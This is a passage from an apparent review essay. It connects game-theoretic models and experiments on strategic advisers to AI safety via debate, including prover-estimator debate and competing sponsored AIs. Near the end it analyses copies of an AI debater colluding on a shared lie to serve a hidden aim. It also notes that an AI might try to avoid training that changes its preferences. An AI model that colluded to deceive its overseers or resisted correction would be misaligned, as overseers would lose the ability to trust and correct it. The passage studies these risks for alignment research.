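But this conclusion depends on the evidence being verifiable. In Beniers and colleagues' version, agents can neither forge nor hide evidence. If advocates could hide it, one who found evidence for the other side would have good reason to do so. The conclusion also depends on the decision maker deciding honestly, because in the example she saves money by keeping the status quo, whatever the evidence shows.

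### Scoring agents on what they expect of each other

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI agents whose preferences and abilities their users don't know. The designer commits to a reward scheme, and the agents then report what they know and act. Training rewards need not cost money, so the designer can make them as large as necessary.

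Two of their examples involve agents who discipline each other. In one, two agents each choose whether to go ahead with a plan, which is equally likely to be sound or unsound. The designer wants both to go ahead if it is sound and both to stop if it isn't, but each agent always prefers to go ahead. If the plan is sound, both agents see a good sign. If it is unsound, one agent, chosen at random, sees a bad sign and the other a good one. The designer sees neither sign, and never has to learn whether the plan was sound.

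The scheme uses the fact that what an agent sees affects what it expects the other to have seen. An agent that saw a bad sign is certain that the other saw a good one. An agent that saw a good sign thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too. The designer treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and scores the forecast:

| Agent's report | Score if the other reports "good" | Score if the other reports "bad" |
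|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Bad" | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw a good sign expects 5/9 from reporting it honestly and 1/3 from lying. An agent that saw a bad sign expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases.

The rest of the reward controls what the agents do. It takes away whatever an agent gains from going ahead and imposes an unlimited penalty for disobeying the designer's instruction to go ahead only if both agents report good signs.

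Bergemann and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can achieve any outcome the agents are able to carry out, as long as different types of agent have different beliefs about their peers. An agent's type includes what it knows, what it wants and what it can do. To score an agent's forecast and cancel its preferences, the designer must know what each possible type would believe about the others and what it would want, though she doesn't need to know which type the agent is. If an agent with good intentions and one with bad intentions have the same beliefs about their peers, the designer can't use the scores to tell them apart. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark, and it requires far more knowledge than a designer is likely to have.

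The scheme also has a bad equilibrium in the example. Suppose one agent always reports a bad sign and the other always reports a good one. Switching would lower the first agent's payoff from 1 to 7/9 and the second's from 1/9 to −1, so neither wants to change. The designer then always stops the plan, even when it is sound.

### Making two biases cancel

In the other example, two agents both know the state, a number *s*, and each chooses a number. The designer wants both choices to equal *s*, but the first agent wants its choice to differ from *s* by *b*₁, and the second by *b*₂. The designer doesn't know either bias, but she knows how they are related and that they have opposite signs.

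The simplest case is equal and opposite biases. Suppose the first agent wants to choose 0.1 too little and the second 0.1 too much. The designer can penalize each agent by 4.5 times the square of the difference between their choices. Each agent then moves towards the other until moving further would no longer benefit it. The first chooses *s* − 0.01 and the second *s* + 0.01, so their errors are a tenth of what they would have been without the penalty. A larger penalty makes the errors smaller. The designer doesn't need to know the size of the biases, since the same penalty reduces the errors from any equal and opposite biases by the same proportion.

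If the second bias is twice the size of the first, equal penalties no longer centre the agents' choices on *s*. With biases of −0.1 and 0.2, equal penalties would bring the choices together around *s* + 0.05. The designer has to penalise the second agent roughly twice as heavily, so that it moves further from its preferred choice. With penalties of about 2.83 and 6.17 times the squared difference, the agents choose *s* − 0.015 and *s* + 0.015.

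Bergemann and colleagues extend this to any known relationship in which one bias falls steadily as the other rises and both are zero at the same time. The difference between the agents' choices then reveals both biases, and the rewards adjust to offset them. Each pair of biases leads to only one equilibrium, so the agents can't settle on a worse one, as they can under the scoring scheme.

The designer must be right about how the two biases are related, though. If she assumes that they are equal and opposite but both agents actually want to choose 0.1 too much, both will choose *s* + 0.1. Because they agree, she never penalises them and cannot tell from their choices that they are wrong. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how best to link the rewards when the biases could be any pair of numbers.

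## Do people in experiments reveal or pool as the theory predicts?

Economists test these models in experiments where some participants act as advisers and others as judges. A computer shows the advisers the true state, and everyone earns money according to the model's payoffs. The experimenters also know the true state, so they can check every claim and decision against it.

*Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) summarises the early experiments, which had one adviser. Advisers revealed less as their bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts, but they told the truth more often than it predicts, and judges were too trusting. With two advisers, theory often allows the judge to learn everything, so people's behaviour can more easily fall short of what it predicts.

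### Advisers exaggerate, often predictably

Vespa and Wilson ran their own experiment with 249 students at New York University. Two advisers saw the right position on each of two circles marked in degrees, and both advisers recommended a position on each circle. The judge then chose a position on each. The judge earned $20 for a perfect decision and lost $8 for every 45 degrees of error, with a minimum payment of $5. The advisers earned money in the same way, but their ideal positions were about 60 degrees from the right ones.

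In the simplest version, the first adviser had a bias only on the second circle, and the second adviser had a bias only on the first. Battaglini's method tells the judge to follow each adviser only on the circle where that adviser has no bias, so exaggeration on the other circle does no harm if the judge uses the method. The advisers behaved much as the method requires. On average, they added about 50 degrees to the truth where they had a bias and less than one degree where they had none.

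In two other versions, both advisers had a stake in both circles. Most advisers still exaggerated towards their own ideal, but their recommendations matched the predicted direction less closely. In these versions, 59% and 49% of recommendations were within 10 degrees of that direction, compared with 82% in the simplest version.

These judges knew each adviser's bias, which helps in correcting for exaggeration. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two advisers reported on a single scale, and only they knew their own biases. They exaggerated consistently, yet their claims at first conveyed more information than the theory predicts. Over time they exaggerated more and communication broke down, so honesty in early rounds may not last.

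Moral discomfort about lying may wear off too. Minozzi and Woon (2013) described the same kind of game to some participants in political language and to others in abstract language. In early rounds, those who read the political version exaggerated more in line with their biases. By the last round, both groups were exaggerating persistently. They conclude that competition crowds out people's aversion to lying. But both groups had the same number of advisers, so practice alone might explain the change.

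### Whether lying pays

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, used a much smaller game, which 492 students in Taiwan played in several versions for 50 rounds each. The right decision combined "left" or "right" with "up" or "down", so the judge had four options. These are the payoffs in points when "left, down" is right:

| Judge's decision | First adviser | Second adviser | Judge |
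|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| Right, up | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Left, down | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Right, down | 0 | 50 | 10 |

In the equilibrium that reveals everything, the judge listens to the first adviser only about left and right, and to the second only about up and down. The first adviser most wants "right, up". But if the second adviser honestly says "down", the first can get only "left, down", worth 20, or "right, down", worth nothing, so the first adviser does best by saying "left".

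When advisers could recommend a full combination, first advisers in this position said "left" only 33% of the time. They most often recommended their favourite combination, "right, up" (47%). When first advisers could say only "left" or "right", and second advisers only "up" or "down", first advisers told the truth 89% of the time.

Both versions have the same fully revealing equilibrium, but judges responded to lies differently. Suppose the first adviser recommended "right, up" and the second "left, down". In equilibrium, the judge would choose "right, down", which gives the first adviser nothing. Judges chose this 52% of the time, but they chose "right, up" 33% of the time. Across all rounds where "left, down" was correct, first advisers who recommended "right, up" earned 21.2 points on average, against 21.3 for those who told the truth, so they had almost nothing to lose by lying. When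 each adviser could answer only one question, at least 91% of the time judges combined the two answers as the theory requires, and advisers rarely gained by lying.

Lai and colleagues also tested what happens when the advisers' answers can form an impossible combination, as they could in the minister's budget. They kept the one-question rule but removed the state in which "right, down" is correct. A judge who hears "right" from one adviser and "down" from the other then knows that somebody is lying. To keep both advisers honest, the judge would have to respond with "left, up" at least 80% of the time, even though that contradicts both.

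Judges did so only 21% of the time. At the end of the experiment, none of them predicted that "left, up" would be correct after such a contradiction. They chose "right, up" 43% of the time. So when "left, down" was right and the second adviser was honest, a first adviser could expect about 36 points for lying, instead of 20 for telling the truth. First advisers in this position were honest 89% of the time at first, but this fell to 40%. Among second advisers in the matching position, honesty fell from 79% to 41%, but this drop was not statistically significant, because in one of the four sessions they stayed honest 90% of the time.

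These results support the theorists who doubted equilibria that rest on strange off-path beliefs. Judges didn't hold the beliefs that would have made dishonesty unprofitable, and many advisers took advantage by lying.

### Inferences that judges miss

Full revelation was an equilibrium in all three versions of Vespa and Wilson's experiment, but judges did much worse when both advisers had a stake in both circles. The last column shows how much the advice improved judges' accuracy, on a scale from blind guessing (0%) to perfect decisions (100%).

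| First adviser's bias on each circle | Second adviser's bias on each circle | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60° | 60°, 0° | 77% |
| −30°, 50° | 50°, 30° | 57% |
| −45°, 45° | 45°, 45° | 40% |

In the first version, judges had 129,600 possible points to choose from and chose exactly the right one in 58 of 240 late rounds. In the other two versions combined, they did so in 1 of 665 rounds.

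An example from the third version shows what judges missed. Suppose the right positions are 100 and 200 degrees. The first adviser exaggerates by 20 degrees, downwards on the first circle and upwards on the second, and so recommends 80 and 220. The second adviser exaggerates by 80 degrees, upwards on both circles, and so recommends 180 and 280.

The advisers exaggerate in opposite directions on the first circle, so the gap of 100 between their recommendations is the sum of their exaggerations. They exaggerate in the same direction on the second circle, so the gap of 60 is the difference. The exaggerations must therefore be 80 and 20, and the judge can subtract them to find the right positions.

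Judges instead treated each circle as a separate problem. On the first they roughly averaged the two recommendations, which gives 130 here instead of 100. On the second they took about the midpoint and subtracted 29 degrees, which gives 221 instead of 200. This makes sense for a single circle because it allows for the advisers' known biases, but it ignores what judges could learn about each circle from the other.

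The advisers' less predictable exaggeration explains at most half of the lost accuracy. Even after allowing for it, Vespa and Wilson found that 56% of judges in the simplest version came very close to the best possible use of the advice, and none did in the other two versions. Giving judges 15 rounds of practice at the end instead of 5 made no substantial difference.

When the decision lies on a single scale, judges can learn everything if they punish advisers for contradicting each other, but less if they ignore the contradictions. Battaglini and colleagues tested both cases as part of an experiment with 320 students in Hong Kong. The right decision was a number from 0 to 100. One adviser wanted a higher number and the other a lower one, and each bias was either 10 or 20. The table shows how much the judge's decision should rise, on average, when the right decision rises by 1.

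| Size of each bias | Prediction if judges punish contradictions | Prediction if judges ignore contradictory reports | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Larger biases clearly made decisions less responsive to the truth, which doesn't fit the equilibrium with punishments. Battaglini and colleagues describe a "confusion effect", in which judges who receive conflicting advice ignore it and choose the middle of the scale.

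But the rival equilibrium isn't an accurate description either. It predicts that judges will choose 50 in 40% of cases when the biases are 10 and in 80% when they are 20, but their decisions were within half a point of 50 in only 4% and 11% of cases. Some of those decisions may not reflect confusion, since Battaglini and colleagues also found that judges averaged exaggerated reports, and averaging 0 and 100 also gives 50.

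### Does a second adviser improve decisions?

Lai and colleagues directly compared having one adviser with having two. In some versions, each adviser agreed with the judge about one of the two questions, regardless of how the other was settled. The table shows how often judges made the right decision in the last 30 rounds. Judges who guessed would be right 25% of the time.

| What advisers could say | Number of advisers | Predicted | Observed |
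|---|---|---|---|
| Full recommendations | One | 50% | 39% |
| Full recommendations | Two | 100% | 48% |
| Full recommendations, with guaranteed agreement on one question | One | 50% | 45% |
| Full recommendations, with guaranteed agreement on one question | Two | 100% | 73% |
| An answer to one question each | Two | 100% | 84% |

A second adviser helped in both comparisons, but by much less than the predicted 50 percentage points. Limiting each adviser to one question helped more than adding an adviser did, and a real judge could set this limit without knowing how to interpret contradictions. The judge would still have to know which question to ask each adviser.

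On a single scale, Battaglini and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from a second adviser at either level of bias, although both equilibria predict a benefit. One reason is that single advisers conveyed more than the theory predicts, so a second had less to add. Another is that judges tended to follow a single adviser, which protected them from very large errors, but had trouble with conflicting advice.

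Battaglini and colleagues also tried restricting the judge to a choice between one adviser's proposal and a fixed status quo. When the biases were small, judges did better if they were free to choose any number.

Judges learned no more from two advisers than from one even when lying cost the advisers money. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari gave two advisers the same information and opposite interests, and charged them for misreporting. Judges learned less than they would have in the most informative equilibrium, and the advisers spent more on lies than they gained from persuading the judge.

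### Advocates who prefer to stay silent

Advisers who can't lie may still keep useful arguments to themselves. Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008), in *Rules of Debate*, studied this with 165 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, over 20 rounds. A listener had to choose a whole number from 0 to 10. The listener's best choice was equally likely to be 0 or 10, and nobody knew which. One advocate wanted 0 and the other wanted 10. Each could make the argument for their own side or stay silent, and an argument convinced the listener only if it favored the listener's best choice. Everyone received 100 points minus the square of the distance between the chosen number and their own ideal.

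If both advocates stay silent, the listener's best choice is 5, and everyone gets 75 points. If the listener learns the truth, one advocate gets 100 and the other gets nothing, an average of 50. Both advocates would therefore prefer the listener to learn nothing. But one of the two drug firms' advisers always gained by showing a conclusive trial report.

Even so, the advocates may still argue. Suppose they speak at the same time, and the listener can't tell which side an unconvincing argument came from. If one advocate is silent, the other has an even chance of winning the listener over by arguing and otherwise leaves the listener at 5. Arguing then earns an average of 87.5 points, compared with 75 for staying silent. If one advocate argues, the other raises their own average from 37.5 to 50 by arguing too. Both should therefore argue, although both would do better if neither did.

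Two changes should make the advocates stay silent. If the listener knows which side made an unconvincing argument, a single argument reveals the answer. If the advocates speak in turn and can always reply, the other side will respond to a failed argument with one of its own.

| When advocates speak | Listener knows the source of an unconvincing argument | Predicted to argue | Argued | Listener learned enough to choose correctly, all rounds | Last five rounds |
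|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | No | Always | 67% | 65% | 66% |
| In turn | No | Never | 35% | 53% | 43% |
| At the same time | Yes | Never | 33% | 51% | 24% |
| In turn | Yes | Never | 33% | 55% | 38% |

When advocates debate in turn, the fourth column counts only the first speaker's opening choice. Advocates argued about twice as often in the one case where the theory predicts they will. In the other three cases, debates became much less informative as participants gained experience. When the listener didn't know where a failed argument came from, the right to reply eventually left listeners worse informed. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a right of reply leaves them better informed.

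Some advocates stayed silent because they thought it was fair for everyone to get 75 points. This may explain why a third of advocates didn't argue even when it was in their interest. It doesn't easily explain the differences between the rules, since silence led to the same equal outcome under every rule.

Fairness also affected listeners. Of the listeners an argument convinced, 82% chose the number that was best for them, and most of the others compromised. For example, by choosing 3 instead of 0, a listener gave up 9 points and gave the losing advocate 51. So a judge who makes the wrong decision in an experiment may still have understood the advice.

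### Recognising the expert

Judges also have trouble when advisers compete to be believed. Hörner and Onuchic cite an experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues (2023) in which many participants who compared expert advice with populist advice failed to identify the expert.

Two studies by Thaler suggest one way this can happen. In the first (2024), participants thought news was more likely to come from a truthful source if it suited their politics. The second (2025) found that people with an incentive to seem truthful may tailor false reports to their audience's political beliefs. Judges who trust a source more when its news suits their politics would give Hörner and Onuchic's quack a reason to play safe.

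### Small stakes, short practice and simple messages

Participants had little at stake. Vespa and Wilson's participants earned between $10 and $40, while those in Taiwan averaged about $28 and those in Hong Kong about $16. A real adviser may gain much more from lying and lose much more if caught, so these experiments don't show whether higher stakes would make advisers more or less honest.

They also had at most 50 rounds to learn. In the first two-adviser version of the game in Taiwan, judges were right 48% of the time over the last 30 rounds and 58% over the last ten, so they might have improved further with more rounds. But more experience doesn't reliably lead to more revelation. Minozzi and Woon's advisers exaggerated more over time, and most of Dickson and colleagues' advocates learned to stay silent.

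The experimenters assigned participants their goals and usually told the judge each adviser's exact bias, which judges outside the laboratory often have to guess. Most participants were students, and experienced judges or negotiators might be better at combining evidence across issues or spotting an adviser who exaggerates more than usual.

Finally, most of these advisers could only name a number or pick from a short list. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2024) suggests that such limits may themselves encourage exaggeration. The advisers also couldn't give reasons, question each other or point out a mistake, as people do in a real debate. Even in the experiment on arguments, the participants never wrote any, and the computer determined which ones were convincing.

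## Which of these models fit AI debate?

In AI debate, the advisers are AI systems whose only reward is the judge's verdict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems to answer questions that people can't check unaided. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most useful true information. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training strengthens whatever behaviour wins. The systems need to debate only during training and can answer questions without debating afterwards.

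"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater has a reason to mention what the other left out, so the judge doesn't need to have thought of the passport or the express service.

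Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They hope that, if this is true, both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They say only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

### Truth without a shared aim

The drug firms' advisers could care about the patient as well as the sale. The debaters in this proposal put zero weight on the truth, because they get the same reward for winning with a lie as for winning with the truth. Therefore, only the judge's ability to check what they say can make them honest.

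The doctor's choice between two drugs illustrates this. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing −1, and each debater may recommend either drug. If both recommend the same drug, the doctor prescribes it and each debater has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 0. If they disagree, they argue, and the doctor sides with the debater who is right with probability *q*.

A liar facing an honest opponent expects (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*, which is below 0 whenever *q* is above one half. An honest debater facing a liar expects 2*q* − 1, which is then better than joining the lie. So honesty is the best choice whatever the other debater does, as long as the doctor is right more often than not after hearing them argue. If she is wrong more often than not, lying is the best choice.

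The result depends on the judge's accuracy on each kind of question, not on her average accuracy. Suppose that after hearing the debaters argue, she is right 80% of the time on nine questions in ten, but only 40% of the time on the tenth, where the truth sounds implausible. If the debaters can tell which kind of question they face, they will both give the right answer on the nine and the wrong answer on the tenth. She is then right 90% of the time, compared with 76% if the debaters always had to take opposite sides. But she gets no warning on the tenth question, because the debaters agree.

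Irving and colleagues share this worry because people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell with the idea that debate helps only judges above a minimum level of ability.

The judge must also be able to check something. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin. Their claims would be cheap talk from debaters with no interest in the truth.

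Debate can still settle questions that are far too large for the judge, if the debaters narrow their dispute to something small. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are in the lower half and how many are in the upper half. These two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of figures adds up and test whether that one number is prime.

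Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single system's answer directly can settle only questions in NP, the class of questions whose answers are quick to check.

The judge may not have to read much of the debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a calculation with a million simple steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits (20 to find the step and three to check it). Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the false step if there is one.

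### How the assumptions compare

| | Cheap talk | Verifiable evidence | Reputation | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What debaters want | A decision that suits them, and often also the right one | A decision that suits them | To look able or to be the one chosen | To win |
| What they know | Usually the exact state | The state, or evidence about it | Their own reading, which may be worthless | The same things as each other, if they are copies |
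| What the judge can check | Whether the claims agree | What debaters show, but not what they hold back | Claims against her own reading or the later outcome | The last small step in dispute |
| Who commits | Usually nobody | Nobody, or a judge who fixes a rule for deciding | Usually nobody | The judge, who follows set instructions on who wins |

AI debate combines the motive in the reputation models with the checking in the evidence models. Heckett and Conitzer's economists also combine the two, since they want only to win and can't get away with false examples. The two chatbots in Hörner and Onuchic's model have the same motive, but only one of them has the information.

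A debate judge can keep this commitment more easily than the doctor can. Suppose Alice names Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, which is better than both. Irving and colleagues want the judge to declare Bob the winner anyway, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This gives Alice a reason to name the best place at the start. A doctor with a patient to treat would be tempted to follow the late suggestion, but during training the judge is only assigning a reward and loses little by keeping to the rule.

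*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes another such rule in the original proposal, under which judges automatically vote against a debater caught lying. People may find these rules unnatural. Irving and colleagues expect that judges may still believe a debater's most moving point after the opponent shows that a lesser point was misleading.

### When the debaters can't show everything

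Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out what happens when the judge has time for only part of the evidence. In their main model, the facts are a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, then they take turns revealing features, which they can't misreport. The judge updates her opinion after each one. Each debater is scored on how much closer their answer is to her final opinion than their opponent's answer is.

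If each debater has time to reveal every relevant feature, both do best by answering correctly, since either could reveal them all. With less time, both may give the same wrong answer. Suppose a drug is safe if it passed all five checks and unsafe otherwise, and it was equally likely to pass or fail each check. The drug passed all five, but each debater can show the doctor only two results. A debater arguing for safety would show two passes, and an opponent would show results unrelated to safety. The doctor wouldn't know the results of the other three checks, so he would think the drug only 12.5% likely to be safe. Both debaters therefore answer "12.5%", although both know the drug is safe.

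Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result changes when the debaters swap turns. A large advantage for the last speaker is a sign that a debate isn't tracking the truth. But this test doesn't detect the problem with the five checks, because the doctor ends up at 12.5% whoever speaks first.

The doctor in this example is naive because she treats the results as if the debaters had picked them at random. A sceptical doctor would ask why the opponent hasn't shown her a failed check, since a single one would prove the drug unsafe. If the opponent knows all the results and wants to win, she can conclude that no check failed. The original proposal relies on this kind of inference. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* notes that the proposal treats a debater's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof, and that it loses some of its power if judges can't rely on such failures.

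Scepticism doesn't help if, for example, the answer depends on whether the number of failed checks is odd or even, because no single result favours either side. Debaters could settle such a question by making claims about groups of checks, as Alice did with prime numbers, but in this model they can reveal only individual results. Kovařík and Carey see broader claims as a promising addition.

Debate works better in their model when the pieces of evidence are independent. Each debater then shows the strongest pieces for their own side. Suppose drug A has three pieces of evidence, which multiply the odds in its favour by 8, 4 and 2, while drug B has four, which multiply its odds by 8, 2, 2 and 2. All the evidence together makes the two drugs equally likely to be the right choice. If each debater can show only two pieces, the doctor sees odds of 32 to 16 and thinks A is 67% likely to be right.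 The debate favours the side whose evidence is concentrated in a few strong pieces. This error shrinks as the debaters get time to show more.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Failing to refute an argument proves little if the flaw is too hard to find. Barnes described this as the obfuscated-argument problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time.

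Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of them does, but not which. The rules only let him choose one range to dispute, so he has a 10% chance of choosing the right one. Alice then divides that range into ten more. After three rounds, the chance that Bob has chosen the right range every time is one in 1,000. Both debaters know that Alice is lying, but Bob can't show the judge where the lie is.

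In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't need to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice chooses one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks that claim down further, and Bob gives new probabilities. If these imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If they imply the opposite, she loses and he gains. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

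In the example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each of Alice's ten claims is 90% likely to be true. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If the next step settles whether her claim about that range is true, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. Alice also gets an opening reward that depends on how well Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer, and a false answer earns her little of it.

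Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities good enough to stop Alice from gaining much, on average over many questions. He finds them by repeatedly testing his estimates against Alice's own methods, so he needs more computing power than she does. The amount he needs grows more than eightfold with each additional claim in a round. With ten claims, this factor alone is about a billion, so in practice Alice has to break each claim into only a few parts.

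An honest Alice faces a different danger, because Bob can exploit an argument that fails if one small part is wrong. Suppose she claims that most of 99 studies support a drug, and exactly 50 do. Bob can say that one of the 50 is wrong without saying which. He then gives each a 98% probability of being right, which is only two percentage points too low but makes Alice's main claim false by his account. If 66 studies support the drug, Bob has to say that 17 of them are wrong and lower each probability to about 74%, an error large enough for Alice to gain from easily.

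The protocol therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The value of ρ is about 4 when 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, but 50 when only 50 do. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who eventually exposes an error can make up for her earlier losses. In the 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability after finding a mistake in an earlier version that affected the main theorem.

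If Alice can find a stable argument and knows whether each of its parts is true, training that reaches the right equilibrium will make her answer nearly all questions correctly. If she can't, the protocol rejects her argument even when her answer is right, so debate needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of question. Alice says which of the smaller claims are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a claim to dispute. If she says that 66 studies support the drug when fewer than half do, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking a false one at random. If he has to pick correctly in three rounds, with a one in four chance each time, he catches the lie in one debate out of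 64. Over 300 debates, he has a 99% chance of catching it at least once.

In this protocol, each debater's best strategy is honesty whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a source of answers. But the saving depends on redundant evidence. If every step of an argument has to be right, finding one false step by chance takes about as many debates as there are steps.

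### Advisers who also care about the decision

These debaters don't care what the judge does with the answer. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) instead studies AI systems that want to influence a decision, which makes them much more like the drug firms' advisers. In one example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each owned or sponsored by a drug company. Each AI prefers better treatment, other things being equal, but also prefers its company's drug.

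Their main condition is that the user's interests match some weighted mix of the AIs' interests. With two drugs, suppose each AI gets *w* for a correct decision and *g* for a sale of its own drug. The average of their payoffs is *w* for a correct decision plus *g*/2 whichever drug the doctor prescribes. The sales motives cancel, leaving the doctor's own interest. This works for any *w* above zero, however large *g* is. Without commitment, the advisers who disagreed in front of the doctor were honest only if *w* was at least as large as *g*.

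Unlike the drug firms' advisers, each AI commits to a way of responding before the case arises, and the doctor knows what it is. The advisers would have gained by promising honesty but couldn't have kept the promise. An AI that can commit to honesty will do so, because once it reveals everything, the doctor can ignore its rival. Both AIs then do better on average than if each argued for its own drug.

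Collina and colleagues' general proof uses the same idea. Suppose any of the AIs could lead the user to the best decision by switching to full honesty, with the same result whichever one switched. In equilibrium no AI can gain by switching, so each already does at least as well as it would under full honesty. The same is then true of any weighted mix of their payoffs, and so of the user if a mix matches the user's interests. If the match is only to within ε, the user may lose up to 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned AI.

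The result also holds if the user tests all the AIs and then relies only on the best one. In this version, the AIs don't need to be able to lead the user to the ideal decision. The user still does about as well as with a perfectly aligned AI that has to communicate in the same way.

The match can fail when an option has no sponsor. Some patients may need no drug, but both AIs gain from a sale and neither gains from leaving a patient untreated. The average therefore favours prescribing something, and competition between the two firms doesn't remove that bias.

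Collina and colleagues also consider AIs that all aim to serve the user's interests but deviate from them in different, random ways. With enough AIs, these errors average out. For ten possible decisions and ten states, their formula gives 415 as the number of AIs for 95% confidence that a simple average is within 0.1 of the user's interests on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors must also be independent, which is doubtful if developers use similar data and methods.

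Collina and colleagues made 100 AI film raters by rewording a single prompt and compared their scores with average human ratings. The best weighted mix had about 75% less squared error than the best single rater. It gave weight to only about 26 of the 100 raters, so a well-chosen mix may not need many AIs. This supports the claim that a mix can match people's interests better than any one AI, but it doesn't show that competing AIs would be honest.

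The commitment assumption is the weakest part of the comparison with real systems. Collina and colleagues justify it by pointing out that a company trains a model at great expense and then releases it with fixed weights, the numbers that determine its responses. But the doctor also has to know how the model behaves, and she may have to infer that from its past answers alone. Collina and colleagues add that cheap-talk models, which assume no commitment, may fit better as AI agents start to remember past interactions and adapt to them.

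### Copies with the same hidden aim

The two debaters in AI debate can be copies of one system. Irving and colleagues recommend this because it keeps them equally strong, so neither can tell lies too clever for the other to refute. But copies also share their mistakes, so if both misread a trial in the same way, neither will correct the other.

The debaters may also share an aim unrelated to winning. The debaters in the earlier example, who get 1 for winning and −1 for losing, might each also value a prescription of drug A at *h*, even when B is right. If one debater is honest, the other expects 1 − 2*q* + (1 − *q*)*h* from lying and 0 from telling the truth, so honesty is stable as long as *h* is at most (2*q* − 1)/(1 − *q*).

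If both debaters say "A" instead, the doctor prescribes A without an argument, and each debater gets *h*. A debater who exposed the lie would get 2*q* − 1 + (1 − *q*)*h*, so lying together is stable when *h* is at least (2*q* − 1)/*q*.

| Chance that the doctor is right after an argument (*q*) | Honesty is stable if *h* is at most | Lying together is stable if *h* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
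| 0.7 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 8.00 | 0.89 |

A more accurate judge deters a lone liar much more than it deters two debaters from telling the same lie. If the judge picks an honest debater over a liar 90% of the time (*q* = 0.9), a debater gains by lying against an honest opponent only if its hidden aim is worth more than eight times as much as a win. Two copies can settle on the same lie when that aim is worth slightly less than a win. The rewards from the debate are completely opposed in both cases, and the copies collude because of what they want outside the debate.

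Changing the rewards can make collusion easier. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected this because the two could then agree on lies that sound consistent. Kovařík and Carey describe this danger as an agreement not to tell on each other. Debaters with different hidden aims would have less reason to protect the same lie, but they might also differ in strength.

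*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several of these problems as open. One is how debate is affected when AI systems with other objectives choose strategically what to reveal, and under what assumptions debate then fails. Another is how independent AI systems must be for safety methods that set them against each other to work.

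Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters can use this freedom to pursue other aims.

### Rewards that change the debater

Economic models take the advisers' preferences as given and derive their behaviour from them. In AI debate, the reward also shapes the debaters' preferences. UK AISI points out that training can change an AI's preferences in response to its earlier behaviour, and that an AI that knows this may try to avoid the change.

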